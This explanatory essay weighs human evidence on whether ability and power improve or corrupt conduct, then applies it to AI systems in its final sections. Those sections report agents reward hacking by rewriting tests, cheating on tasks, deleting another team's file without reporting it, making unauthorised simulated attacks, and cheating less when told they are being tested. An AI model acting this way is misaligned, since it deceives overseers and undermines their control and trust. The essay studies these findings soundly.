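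Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. Kahan and Peters reported a successful replication, but Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American population. The claim that numerate people are *more* partisan in their reasoning is therefore doubtful, but neither study found evidence that numerical ability protects people from partisanship.

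Greater ability doesn't seem to help people notice their own biases either. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several common errors of judgment to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each one. Most participants thought others were more prone. People with higher scores on tests of thinking showed this *bias blind spot* at least as strongly as the rest, and slightly more strongly on several measures.

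West and colleagues also tested whether participants made these errors. Those who saw themselves as less biased than others were not generally better at avoiding them, which is evidence against the idea that able people are right to think they make fewer errors. An able person who has rationalised a decision may therefore be no more likely than anyone else to suspect it.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

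Philosophers ought to be especially good at separating reasons from excuses. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by giving philosophers and others pairs of moral problems in different orders. In one problem, a person can save five people from a runaway vehicle by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one other person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the vehicle's path.

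People who read about the pushing first tended to condemn it, and then to judge diverting the vehicle more harshly too. People who read about the diversion first were more likely to accept it and still condemn the pushing. The order of the cases is irrelevant to which acts are right, but it affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, including the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. This doctrine would justify treating the two cases differently, and philosophers were more likely to endorse it if the order of the cases had led them to judge them differently. Rust and Schwitzgebel take this as evidence that philosophers, perhaps especially those with doctorates in ethics, may be particularly prone to adopting principles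 that justify judgments they have already made.

In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged some participants to take their time and consider how they would respond to different versions of a case. The order in which the cases appeared still affected their judgments. Reflection can't remove an influence that people don't know about, and a philosopher who can cite a principle for a judgment may feel no need to check it further.

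The philosophers, however, had nothing to gain from either answer. They were defending an earlier judgment rather than something they wanted, such as a cookie. The experiment also counts in reasoning's favour, because someone who condemns the pushing and then the diversion as well is trying to treat like cases alike, which is the motive that Singer thought could widen people's concern for others. But consistency alone doesn't determine which judgment to revise.

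### Telling excuses from corrections

Rust and Schwitzgebel find it hard to believe that reasoning never corrects anyone. A person may come to see that homosexuality is not wrong, or that a sexist habit they once approved of is wrong, and then change how they behave. They accept that emotion and social pressure make such changes much more likely. The classes on eating meat are better evidence than these examples, because students who used arguments only as excuses would have found a reason to keep buying meat as before.

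People who reason to correct their biases and people who reason to excuse them can both give fluent reasons, so their opinions alone can't tell us which they are doing. It would help to have the same people judge a rule both when they gain from it and when they lose. Suppose that 55 percent of less able people call the rule fair when they gain and 45 percent when they lose. That 10-point gap should be wider among more able people if skill supplies excuses, and narrower if it corrects bias. The researchers would then have to record whether people follow the rule when nobody is watching.

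The studies of numeracy, blind spots and the order of cases measured only people's answers to questions. The cooperation experiments measured how people treated each other, with real money at stake, but they varied how people made decisions rather than how well they could argue. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* found that encouraging players to deliberate made them punish uncooperative partners more. It also increased hypocritical punishment, in which the punisher had been uncooperative too.

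The Israeli die-roll experiment comes closest to directly testing whether ability mainly helps people excuse themselves. If it did, the soldiers with higher test scores should have claimed more leave than the others, since excuses for adding a point or two are easy to find. They claimed less, though this may be because their upbringing had made them more honest. Even so, their ability did not cancel out that effect.

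A better test could borrow its setting from *Intuition, reflection, and prosociality*, a field experiment in which people received a misdirected email that they could either report or try to profit from. They did not know they were in a study. Six months earlier, a laboratory experiment had measured how intuitively and how prosocially they tended to behave. If researchers also measured how well people could argue for a conclusion they liked, they could find out whether the best arguers were more likely to report the email or to try to profit from it.

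## Power without added competence, and competence that brings power

In the experiments on reasoning, participants had much the same choices and hardly any had authority over others. Outside the laboratory, able and educated people often end up in charge of others, so it is hard to tell whether their conduct reflects their ability or their position. Researchers can separate the two by giving power to people chosen at random.

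*Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2013) describes two possible effects of power, which may change the people who hold it or free them to express traits they already had. In the simple model, changing people would alter *a*, the weight a person gives to others' gains, while freeing them would leave *a* the same but add options or remove penalties.

### How experimenters give people power

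*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) describes how experiments usually manipulate power. Some experimenters randomly make one participant a leader, who assigns tasks to a subordinate and evaluates and rewards the work. Others give one person control over money, as in the dictator game. More often, participants only think about power. They write about a time when they had power over somebody or somebody had power over them. They may also imagine being a boss or an employee, search a grid for words such as "authority" or "obey", or lean back with their feet on a desk.

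None of this makes anyone better at understanding a situation or carrying out a plan. A student who has been a leader for twenty minutes has gained only the role. Because chance decides who gets the power, the groups should also start out with similar abilities and values. Studies of intelligence don't separate ability from power in this way, since a Swede with a high enlistment score is also likely to have a better job and more money than other men.

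In one common version, participants fill in a leadership questionnaire, and the experimenter tells them that their answers have made them a leader or an employee. This version isolates the effect of power less well, because the new leaders may now think they are more able or deserve more, even though their ability hasn't changed.

Feeling powerful is also different from having power. Writing about an old job gives people no control over others, so it is a poor imitation of high office. But it is a good way to test whether the feeling alone changes people, because their options and penalties stay the same.

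### Temporary power and generosity

Zhu and colleagues combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. On average, temporary power had no clear effect on prosocial behaviour (−0.08 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.26 to 0.11). The average was −0.10 for the 29 results from experiments with assigned roles or control over resources, and −0.03 for the 66 from experiments where people recalled or imagined power.

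The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, from −2.20 to 1.89. Part of the variation depended on whether other people could see the behaviour. Power increased prosocial behaviour by 0.75 standard deviations when they could, but the effect was −0.37, just short of statistical significance, when they couldn't. Power also made people more responsive to appeals that stressed what the giver would gain (0.72), but not to appeals that stressed the good of others (−0.07).

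We would expect this pattern if power makes people care less about others and more about their image. It would be good evidence that power erodes values if it were reliable, but the figure for visible behaviour comes from only ten results. Four of them come from a thesis and an article whose experiments match in sample size and proportion of women, so they may be the same two experiments counted twice. The published list of results also includes more than a dozen that have a minus sign but an entirely positive confidence interval. If the minus signs are wrong, the true average is higher than −0.08.

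Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, found something close to the opposite. They distinguished power from status, the respect a person gets from others. In experiments with 824 people, those in powerful roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to help someone when doing so would harm their own reputation. In a separate study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous dictator game, while those who felt higher in status gave less. The dictator game result is only a correlation, but it does not fit the idea that powerful people are generous mainly for show. Some of the earlier experiments may have raised people's sense of status along with their sense of power.

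### Boldness

A much larger analysis of mood, attention and behaviour in general, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), tests a theory that Dacher Keltner and others proposed in 2003. They argued that power draws people's attention to rewards, lifts their mood and loosens their restraint, while a lack of power makes them watchful and cautious. The results, from 432 manuscripts and 269,534 participants, supported the theory. Power was more strongly linked with pursuing rewards than with disregarding threats, and it seemed to affect behaviour largely through people's feelings.

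Boldness can make people behave worse without changing their values. In the model's first illustration, the man refrained because an expected penalty of 6 lowered his act's score to −2. If feeling powerful leads him to treat the penalty as only 3, the score rises to +1 and he goes ahead. He cares about other people as much as before, but he judges risks less well, so the feeling of power has made him slightly less competent.

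The same boldness might lead a shy person to step in when a stranger is in trouble. *Why power makes people bolder*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that Tyler Sabey, who led the analysis, links power to helping others and speaking up, and also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. He compares power to caffeine because he thinks power strengthens whatever tendencies people already have. That is plausible, but average effects can't confirm it, because they would look the same if power made everyone both more helpful and more aggressive.

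### Wealth and rank

Money is a form of power because it gives people more options and makes some penalties, such as parking fines, easier to bear. It also lasts much longer than a role in an experiment. The best-known claim that it makes people behave badly comes from Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012), in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. In two of their seven studies, they watched drivers at junctions and crossings and judged each driver's social class by the car. Drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to break the law, for example by cutting off other drivers. In the laboratory studies, people of higher class were more likely to take things meant for others, lie in a negotiation and cheat to win a prize.

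The driving results have not held up. In *Social status and unethical behavior*, Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023) ran larger, preregistered replications of both studies and found no evidence that people of higher status behaved worse. FORRT's replication atlas lists three attempts to repeat parts of the original paper; two failed and one had mixed results. *Having Less, Giving More* reports two preregistered replications of a related claim, that poorer people are more generous, and concludes that the original finding may apply much less widely than first suggested.

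*Social class and prosociality* (2025) combines 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. People of higher class were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065. Class accounted for about 0.4 percent of the variation in prosociality (0.065 squared), which is too little to notice in everyday life. The correlation was 0.065 for public behaviour and 0.016 for private behaviour.

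The way researchers measured behaviour mattered as much as who was watching. According to the supplement to *Social class and prosociality*, the correlation between social class and prosocial behaviour was 0.104 when people reported what they or others had done, but 0.016, which could be due to chance, when researchers observed the behaviour themselves. Better-off people may exaggerate more, or they may help in ways that a laboratory doesn't capture. They helped organisations more (0.082), but not their families, friends and acquaintances (−0.016). This resembles the American finding that genetic scores for education predicted formal volunteering but not favours for neighbours.

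The supplement also gives separate figures for income, which is closer to power, and education, which is closer to competence. Both had weak positive links with prosocial behaviour overall (0.061 for income and 0.072 for education). In laboratory tests, education still had a small positive link (0.046), while income had essentially none (0.008). These are comparisons between different people, so they can't show that income or education changes anyone. Still, the small average difference in the other direction across 471 studies would be surprising if wealth generally made people callous.

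### The right to punish

Being able to make other people obey is quite different from recalling power or earning a good salary. *Abuse of power* (Hoeft and Mill, 2024) tested something closer to it in an experiment with 384 people in Bonn. Groups of four played the public goods game from the time-pressure experiments for 30 rounds, and in each round everyone had 20 tokens to keep or put into the common pot.

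One randomly chosen member of each group was the punisher for the whole game. After each round, the punisher saw what everyone had contributed and could reduce the others' earnings at no cost to themselves. Nobody could punish the punisher. Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when a punisher penalised someone who had contributed more than the punisher had.

Of the 96 punishers, 80 (83 percent) did this at least once, and roughly six in ten did it in more than ten rounds. Punishers contributed an average of 9.4 tokens a round and the others 16.2. At those averages, a punisher earned about 39.6 tokens a round, while each of the others earned 32.8 before any penalties.

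People whose values had not changed could produce the same result, even though it looks like corruption. As before, contributing is worthwhile in itself only for someone with an *a* above one third. Ordinary players with a lower *a* still had a reason to contribute, because the punisher might fine them if they didn't. Punishers had no such reason, and they earned half a token from every token that the threat of a fine led someone else to contribute. They contributed 47 percent of their own tokens, about what people usually contribute at the start of public goods games without punishment. Hoeft and Mill did not run a version without a punisher, so they could not check whether these people would have contributed more if they had never held power.

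The researchers also varied the punishers' power. Some could take away just enough to cancel the benefit of contributing nothing, while others could wipe out everyone's earnings. The more powerful punishers did not contribute significantly less. When individual contributions were secret, though, their abuse grew faster over the 30 rounds, mostly because they came to demand more from others.

Letting the group see each contribution reduced abuse by the most powerful punishers. The average gap between what they demanded and what they contributed was 8.5 tokens when contributions were secret and 4.0 when they were public. The group still couldn't hold them to account, so shame or a sense of responsibility is a more likely explanation than fear. Among the less powerful punishers, making contributions public made no clear difference on average. Hoeft and Mill had predicted that it would restrain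 the most powerful punishers less than the others, and each version had only 24 groups, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Does power reveal character?

Michelle Obama told the 2012 Democratic convention: "Being president doesn't change who you are. It reveals who you are." Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) argues that research supports her. If so, people with different values should behave more differently from one another when they gain power, and their earlier values should predict how each person's behavior changes.

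The Bonn punishers fit the first prediction fairly well. They had all received the same role by chance, but the two largest groups among them were those who contributed everything and those who contributed nothing. Among the most powerful punishers, 22 percent contributed everything when contributions were secret and 50 percent did so when they were public, so for many people, the "true" character they showed depended on whether others could see what they gave.

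*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) tested the second prediction in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. It measured *moral identity*, how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and people with a strong one acted less selfishly.

The absence of punishment does not explain why power made some people less selfish, because removing a penalty can make a selfish act more attractive but not less. These people may have had less to fear from behaving well, as when a newly promoted manager can at last object to how the firm treats its cleaners. DeCelles and colleagues instead propose that power made them more aware of the moral side of a decision and made the others less aware. Someone who notices more of the harm an act would do may refrain from it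 even if their *a* has not changed.

But power can amplify thoughts that have little to do with character. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Grigorios Lamprinakos describes two experiments in which he and his colleagues asked people to list either good or bad thoughts about cheating, then recall a time when they had been powerful or powerless. In the second experiment, online workers could earn up to $4 by solving problems and could exaggerate how many they had solved. Recalling power led to more cheating among those who had listed good thoughts about it and less among those who had listed bad ones.

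Minutes earlier, the experimenters had chosen which thoughts each person would list. Power therefore made people act on whatever was in their minds, even a passing thought suggested by someone else, which is hardly a person's true self. Roles can have a similar influence. Joshi and Fast (2013) found in three experiments that people identified more with a role when it carried power, and behaved more as the role required. The same woman might therefore become gentler if she ran a nursery and harsher if she ran a prison.

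Culture may also affect what people do with power. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) report that power went with more corruption, including bribe-taking, among people with individualist values, and with less among people with collectivist ones. But their four studies had only 447 participants in total. Zhu and colleagues found no significant cultural difference in how power affected prosocial behaviour, and the average effect was slightly lower in Eastern samples (−0.13) than in Western ones (0.02), the opposite of the pattern Cai and colleagues' result would suggest. Both findings could be right, since corruption isn't the same as a lack of generosity, but the larger body of evidence gives little reason to expect a general difference between cultures.

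One experiment did find a change in how people think. *Does power corrupt the mind?* separates two aspects of a leader's power, the number of followers and the number of ways the leader can divide money with them. Leaders with more ways to divide the money took more for themselves but reasoned about moral questions no differently, which is what we would expect if they had more options but the same values. Leaders with more followers relied less on principles in their moral reasoning, and there was some evidence that this made them more selfish. This second result is closer to a change in the person, though the weaker reasoning may come from distraction or self-importance and need not mean that *a* has fallen.

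These experiments fit amplification better than they fit a general rule that power corrupts. But most of them lasted about an hour or less, so they don't show that values survive years of being surrounded by people who are afraid to disagree. Lasting circumstances can change people: the students who competed with one another for two years were still less prosocial four years later. A proper test would measure the same people before, during and after their time in office.

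### When knowledge makes harm easier

Temporary leaders gain power without becoming more competent. In ordinary life, power and competence often rise together because people who know more can do more. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu drew on this link in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) to warn about drugs, genetic changes and other methods that might one day make people much better at remembering and reasoning.

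Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. A driver can kill several pedestrians in a few seconds but will rarely have the chance to save as many. Scientific progress increases the damage one person or a small group can do, for example with a biological weapon. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress and let more people make use of it. Since a single malicious person might be enough to cause a catastrophe, they conclude that enhancing people's intelligence without also improving their moral character would be dangerous. They wanted urgent research into biological ways of making people more altruistic and fair, and thought that any that were safe and effective should be compulsory.

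The argument doesn't require intelligence to make anyone worse. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could, and that 1,000 people have the means. The expected number of people with both the means and the will is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.001. Now suppose that enhancement gives a million people the means but halves the share who would commit mass murder, which is roughly the difference in risk of a violent conviction between Swedish brothers of high and low ability. The expected number rises to 1,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.5, which is 500 times higher.

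The bioethicist John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), arguing in part that goodness requires the freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". A treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would remove that freedom, and with it any credit for behaving well.

Harris also argues that better reasoning and education are the main forms of moral enhancement. Racism, for instance, rests partly on false beliefs that evidence can correct, and well-meaning people do harm when they misunderstand a situation. He adds that humanity needs more knowledge to protect itself from disease and other dangers, so holding back cognitive enhancement could also lead to deaths. The calculation above counts the extra people who could make a weapon but omits those who could detect one or develop a vaccine.

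Persson and Savulescu answered that naturally kind people are no less free than others, so a treatment that made more people like them need not take away anyone's freedom. The German mentoring programme gives this some support, since the children became more generous but could still keep all the stars for themselves. Harris's objection is much stronger against a treatment that makes certain choices impossible than against one that changes how much people care.

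The evidence on ethics teaching partly supports Harris, since the students who bought less meat after a class may simply have learned something about how the animals live. But ethics professors behave much like their colleagues, so better reasoning does not seem to reliably improve conduct. Neither argument is really about average people. Persson and Savulescu worry about a tiny number of very dangerous people, and we can learn almost nothing about them from studies of a few hundred students or professors.

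### Do better-educated leaders govern better?

National leaders combine education with a great deal of power. *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) uses data on more than 1,000 of them between 1875 and 2004. Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so the paper looks at those who died of natural causes or left because of a terminal illness, when the timing had nothing to do with their performance. Besley and colleagues estimate that annual growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the departure of a leader with a postgraduate education, and by 0.05 points after that of a leader without one.

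Illness makes the timing of a leader's departure close to random, but it doesn't determine which countries have educated leaders. Besley and Reynal-Querol, in *Do democracies select more educated leaders?*, found that democracies were about 20 percent more likely than autocracies to select highly educated leaders. The sudden loss of an educated leader may therefore have different effects from the loss of a less educated one partly because educated leaders are more common in democracies. Even if education does make leaders better at producing growth, this would be evidence of competence and not of concern for the public, because a leader who cares only about staying in office also has good reason to want a growing economy.

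Corruption is a better measure of conduct. In *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016), Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu found that politicians with degrees did about as well as those without, or worse. National leaders with degrees did not govern more prosperous countries, and members of the US Congress with degrees did not pass more bills. In Brazil, where the government randomly chose towns for audits of their federal spending, mayors with degrees were no less likely to be corrupt.

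Random audits avoid one of the problems with records of white-collar crime, though educated mayors could still look more honest than they were if they were better at hiding theft. The audits didn't show them to be more honest than other mayors, so the Brazilian evidence doesn't support the idea that education improves how people use power. But a degree is a rough measure of competence, and perhaps voters elect a mayor without one only when they have other reasons to trust him, which could conceal a real effect of education.

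### Four combinations

The table sorts some of the main findings by whether people gained competence, power, both or neither.

| | No added power | Added power |
|---|---|---|
| No added competence | Mentoring made German children more generous; two years of competition made students less prosocial | Temporary power had no consistent effect on generosity; 83 percent of punishers in Bonn abused their position at least once |
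| Added competence | Classes about meat reduced meat purchases; a stricter ethics exam went with less misconduct among advisers | Longer schooling, which also raised pay, seems to have reduced informal helping by Turkish men; findings on educated leaders conflict |

Only the top right cell contains many experiments. The bottom left is nearly empty, because the classes and the exam taught people about particular subjects without making them more able in general. Old age comes closest to a test of general ability, but researchers can observe only a decline. The laboratory games and the surveys of ethicists hold power roughly equal, but they compare different people rather than following anyone as their competence grows. The able players cooperated less once they saw that they had outscored their partners, but they had gained only information, not competence.

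The bottom right cell also contains almost no studies that can separate the two causes. Schooling changes skills, income and friendships together, and presidents' degrees are not randomly assigned. To fill part of this gap, a government could randomly choose some of its new officials for extra training and, separately, give some of them more freedom to award contracts, then audit them all. If the trained officials were more honest when closely supervised but not when given more freedom, the training would have taught them what was prudent without changing what they cared about.

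## What the human evidence can say about AI systems that grow more capable

As developers make an AI system more competent, they often make it more powerful too, by giving it more freedom to act. Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that this will end badly by default. He expects some future system to become good at fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, without its good behaviour carrying over to them.

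His reason is that a system learns abilities and aims differently in training. It learns the same ways of thinking accurately from many tasks, because the same logic and facts apply to all of them. But a wrong aim can produce the right behaviour throughout training, and then nothing corrects it.

Suppose that developers reward a system whenever its computer code passes a set of tests. As long as the system can't alter the tests, it will earn the same rewards whether its aim is to write working code or to pass the tests. Once it can alter them, a system whose aim is to pass the tests has a reason to rewrite them and leave the code broken. This fits the intact reading of competence, since the system's aim stayed the same as it became more capable, but that stability is reassuring only if the aim was right to begin with.

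Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire, not a desire for descendants as such. Once people understood reproduction, they invented condoms. They did not need better brains for this, since human brains have changed little in 100,000 years. So the closest human parallel to Soares's claim is the growth of knowledge over history, which studies comparing more and less intelligent people don't measure.

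The example is open to dispute, since most people still want children and the species has not died out. Developers can also test, monitor and retrain their systems, whereas natural selection involved no inspection of motives and no intervention when behaviour drifted.

Some researchers make the opposite claim, that good aims extend further than abilities, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, nearly everyone is against creating a plague, though hardly anyone knows how to do it. A system that had absorbed such preferences could apply them to things it had not yet learned to do. Whether this works depends on whether the system acts on those preferences or has only learned to give answers that its graders approve of.

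Good answers to moral questions don't show which of these has happened, and Soares said in advance that he would not count them as much evidence either way. He named some things that might change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence. But he admitted that most of the early evidence he expected had already appeared, so people who doubted him then would probably keep doubting him until it was too late. He called this inconvenient, and it also makes his view hard to test.

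### Two arguments from people

The argument that more capable AI systems will behave better rests on three claims. The first is that more able people behave at least as well as others, which is true on the whole. In Sweden they give and vote more and commit fewer violent crimes, and even in anonymous games they show no consistent tendency to be meaner. The second is that they behave well because understanding has improved what they care about. The evidence for this is much weaker, since prudence, better organisation and upbringing could explain most of the findings, perhaps even the Israeli soldiers' honesty in reporting their dice rolls. The third is that whatever connects understanding with good values in people would also connect them in a machine, which no study of people can test.

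People who worry about more capable AI systems argue that intelligence serves whatever aims are already there, and that able people behave well mainly because they live among equals who can reward and punish them. They conclude that a far more capable AI system, which would not depend on people in this way, would have no such reason to treat them well.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma from Warwick shows how this could happen. With a 0.75 chance of another round, two players who keep cooperating earn 192 units each on average. A player who always defects earns 125 if the partner retaliates, but 4 × 50 = 200 if the partner can't retaliate and keeps cooperating. If q is the chance that the partner can retaliate, always defecting earns an average of 200 − 75q, which is more than 192 when q is below 8/75, or about 11 percent. A selfish player who cooperated with an equal would therefore defect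 against a partner who was weak enough, even if the player's values hadn't changed.

But even slight concern for the partner would prevent it, since an *a* above about 0.06 is enough to make a player cooperate with a cooperator, even a helpless one. The temptation matters as much as the concern. If defecting paid 84 instead of 50, the player would gain as much as the partner lost, and only an *a* above 1 would prevent it. The argument for worry therefore holds only if an AI system cares almost nothing about people or stands to gain a great deal by harming them.

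It also overstates how far human decency depends on equality. British blood donors get nothing from the strangers they help, and temporary power has no consistent effect on generosity. The treatment of farm animals, which can't retaliate, is less encouraging.

### How AI systems differ from people

The range of human ability is narrow. In the Swedish registers, the share of men who gave to charity rose by about 7 percentage points for each standard deviation of ability, from a base of roughly 17 percent. If that trend continued in a straight line, 101 percent of men would give at twelve standard deviations above average, which is impossible, so it must flatten or reverse somewhere. The data can't show where. This weakens the hopeful argument more than the worried one, because the hopeful argument needs the trend to continue, while the worried argument is about incentives and doesn't require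 any particular level of ability.

People also share a biological basis for caring about others, including attachment to their children and distress at another person's pain. The opening post of *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, an online discussion of Jones's study of SAT scores, objects that all the players were human, so the result has no implications for minds without human motivations. This again favours the worried side, because if greater understanding improves people by informing their sympathy, it may do nothing for a system that has no sympathy.

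AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which describes what people want, fear and resent in far more detail than evolution could convey through hunger or pain. This only partly supports the hopeful side, because a system can use that knowledge to manipulate people as well as to please them.

People grow up around parents, teachers and playmates who can punish them, and for most of their lives they deal with others of roughly equal strength. The worried argument is right that this gives able people a selfish reason to behave well. AI training also involves a kind of sanction, and a stricter one, since developers can score a system's answers many thousands of times. But a grader can reward only what it notices, so a system that fools its grader receives the same reward as an honest one. A child who gets away with a lie at least knows that a friend may find out later.

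Hardly any study follows people as their general ability grows, a gap that appears in the table of competence and power. This weakens both arguments, because Soares's claim is about what happens as a system gains ability. Developers can make a better comparison by running the same model with and without extra reasoning.

Developers can train a system's aims and abilities together, which schools can do only loosely. A German mentoring programme made children more generous, and there is no obvious reason why a developer could not attempt something similar with a very capable system. This supports the hope that such systems could behave well, but not the argument that greater understanding would make them do so, because the good behaviour would come from the training. Training aims and abilities together also means that a more capable model may behave better or worse for reasons unrelated to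 its ability.

A capable system might also reflect on its values and reject some of them. Ethics professors revise their opinions this way, but they still behave much like their colleagues, perhaps because of habit and the influence of the people around them. A system that acted more consistently on its conclusions could become morally better than its makers, or its reasoning could lead it to abandon the values they gave it.

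One reason for optimism is that any mind with several conflicting values has to find a way of weighing them. It might propose a rule, look for cases in which the rule would go badly wrong, and revise it, much as moral philosophers do. If so, AI systems might come to reason about ethics as humans do without having a human history. But they could still reach different conclusions from humans if they started from different values.

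### Reasoning models in economic games

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had language models play six economic games, 100 times each. They paired models from four developers. In each pair, one model answered directly and the other was a *reasoning model*, which works through intermediate steps before answering.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player had 100 points and could keep them or give them to the partner, who would receive 200. Giving has the same effect on both players' points whatever the partner does, so in the simple model a player should give if *a* is above 0.5, regardless of what they expect from the partner. This makes the choice a cleaner measure of concern than the one in the Warwick game. However, the instructions called future interaction "uncertain", so a prudent egoist might cooperate in case the players met again.

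| Models (direct → reasoning) | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game | Share given away in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek: V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same, with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

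The two models in a pair can differ in their training as well as in how much they reason. But Li and Shirado also had the same model, GPT-4o, write out its reasoning before it chose in the public goods game. With fifteen steps of reasoning, it contributed 33 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent without them, so reasoning alone can have a large effect.

Reasoning need not change how often a model cooperates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even though it answered directly. The differences between developers were about as large as any difference reasoning made.

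The drop in cooperation may not reflect the models' values at all, even though it looks as if those values have eroded. The instructions didn't tell the models what to aim for. In one trial, GPT-4o's reasoning ended with a step about ensuring self-interest, which nobody had asked for. A model that reasons at length may be treating the game as a puzzle whose right answer is the one that earns the most points.

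The dictator game results fit that explanation better than they fit greed. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in either of the other games, but it gave away 28 percent of its points in the dictator game, where there was nothing to work out, compared with 20 percent for the Spanish students. Under the simple model, a player who will give up one point to bring a partner one point should be even more willing to give up 100 points to bring the partner 200. However, the partner in the dictator game started with nothing, which may have made a gift seem more appropriate.

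Li and Shirado compare their results with the 2012 finding that people who decide quickly contribute more, but the resemblance to people is weak. Later, larger experiments found that hurrying people has little or no effect on cooperation, whereas o1 cooperated 79 percentage points less often than GPT-4o.

The parallel between people and AI models is weaker still in repeated games. More able students at Warwick learned to cooperate when it benefited them, but groups of four o1 models contributed only about 20 percent of the time over ten rounds. They earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o models. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less. Neither the models nor the Warwick students knew how many rounds they would play, so that doesn't explain the difference.

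All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The experiment is evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation, but it is not evidence that current systems are uncooperative.

### Cheating on tasks

Newer evidence comes from tests of *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking many actions on their own. An agent may find a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In December 2026, the company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports how often 20 models used such shortcuts in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent of runs.

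Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the figures at the other end of the range, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most capable models, had the lowest cheating rate, so capability doesn't make cheating inevitable. It cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, compared with 14.1 percent for its predecessor, Opus 5. This drop may not support the hopeful argument, because Anthropic could have changed how it trained the model against cheating as well as making it more capable. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

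The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tests of hacking skills to look for a link between capability and cheating across models from different developers. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear rise or fall in the cheating rate with capability, and the institute concludes that training methods substantially affect the rate. That is also the most plausible explanation of the Gray Swan figures. To confirm it, a developer could train several copies of one model to the same level of ability, varying only the training against cheating, and then keep that training fixed while varying ability.

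Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Strict rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Ability can't explain the drop, because the models' abilities didn't change. Four models, however, cheated more after receiving anti-cheating instructions.

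A low rate of misconduct in a test may also show only that a model behaves well when it detects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent, while cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick study of a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds up, the newer model resembles a person who is more honest when watched, and its greater competence has made its conduct in tests a poorer guide to its conduct elsewhere.

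Good behaviour in one kind of test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one that did best in Gray Swan's tests, made unauthorised attacks in simulated hacking exercises more often than two older OpenAI models did. The institute ran these exercises before Astra's release, with some of the model's safeguards switched off. Soares's claim predicts this kind of result, but one comparison of three models is far from establishing the claim.

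Knowing that an act is wrong did not always prevent it. In some of the institute's tests, a model wrote in its reasoning that an action might be cheating, then took it anyway. AISI does not assume an intention to deceive when it uses the word "cheating", and some models may have misunderstood the rules. Still, these cases resemble Aristotle's example of a man who can say the right words but acts against them.

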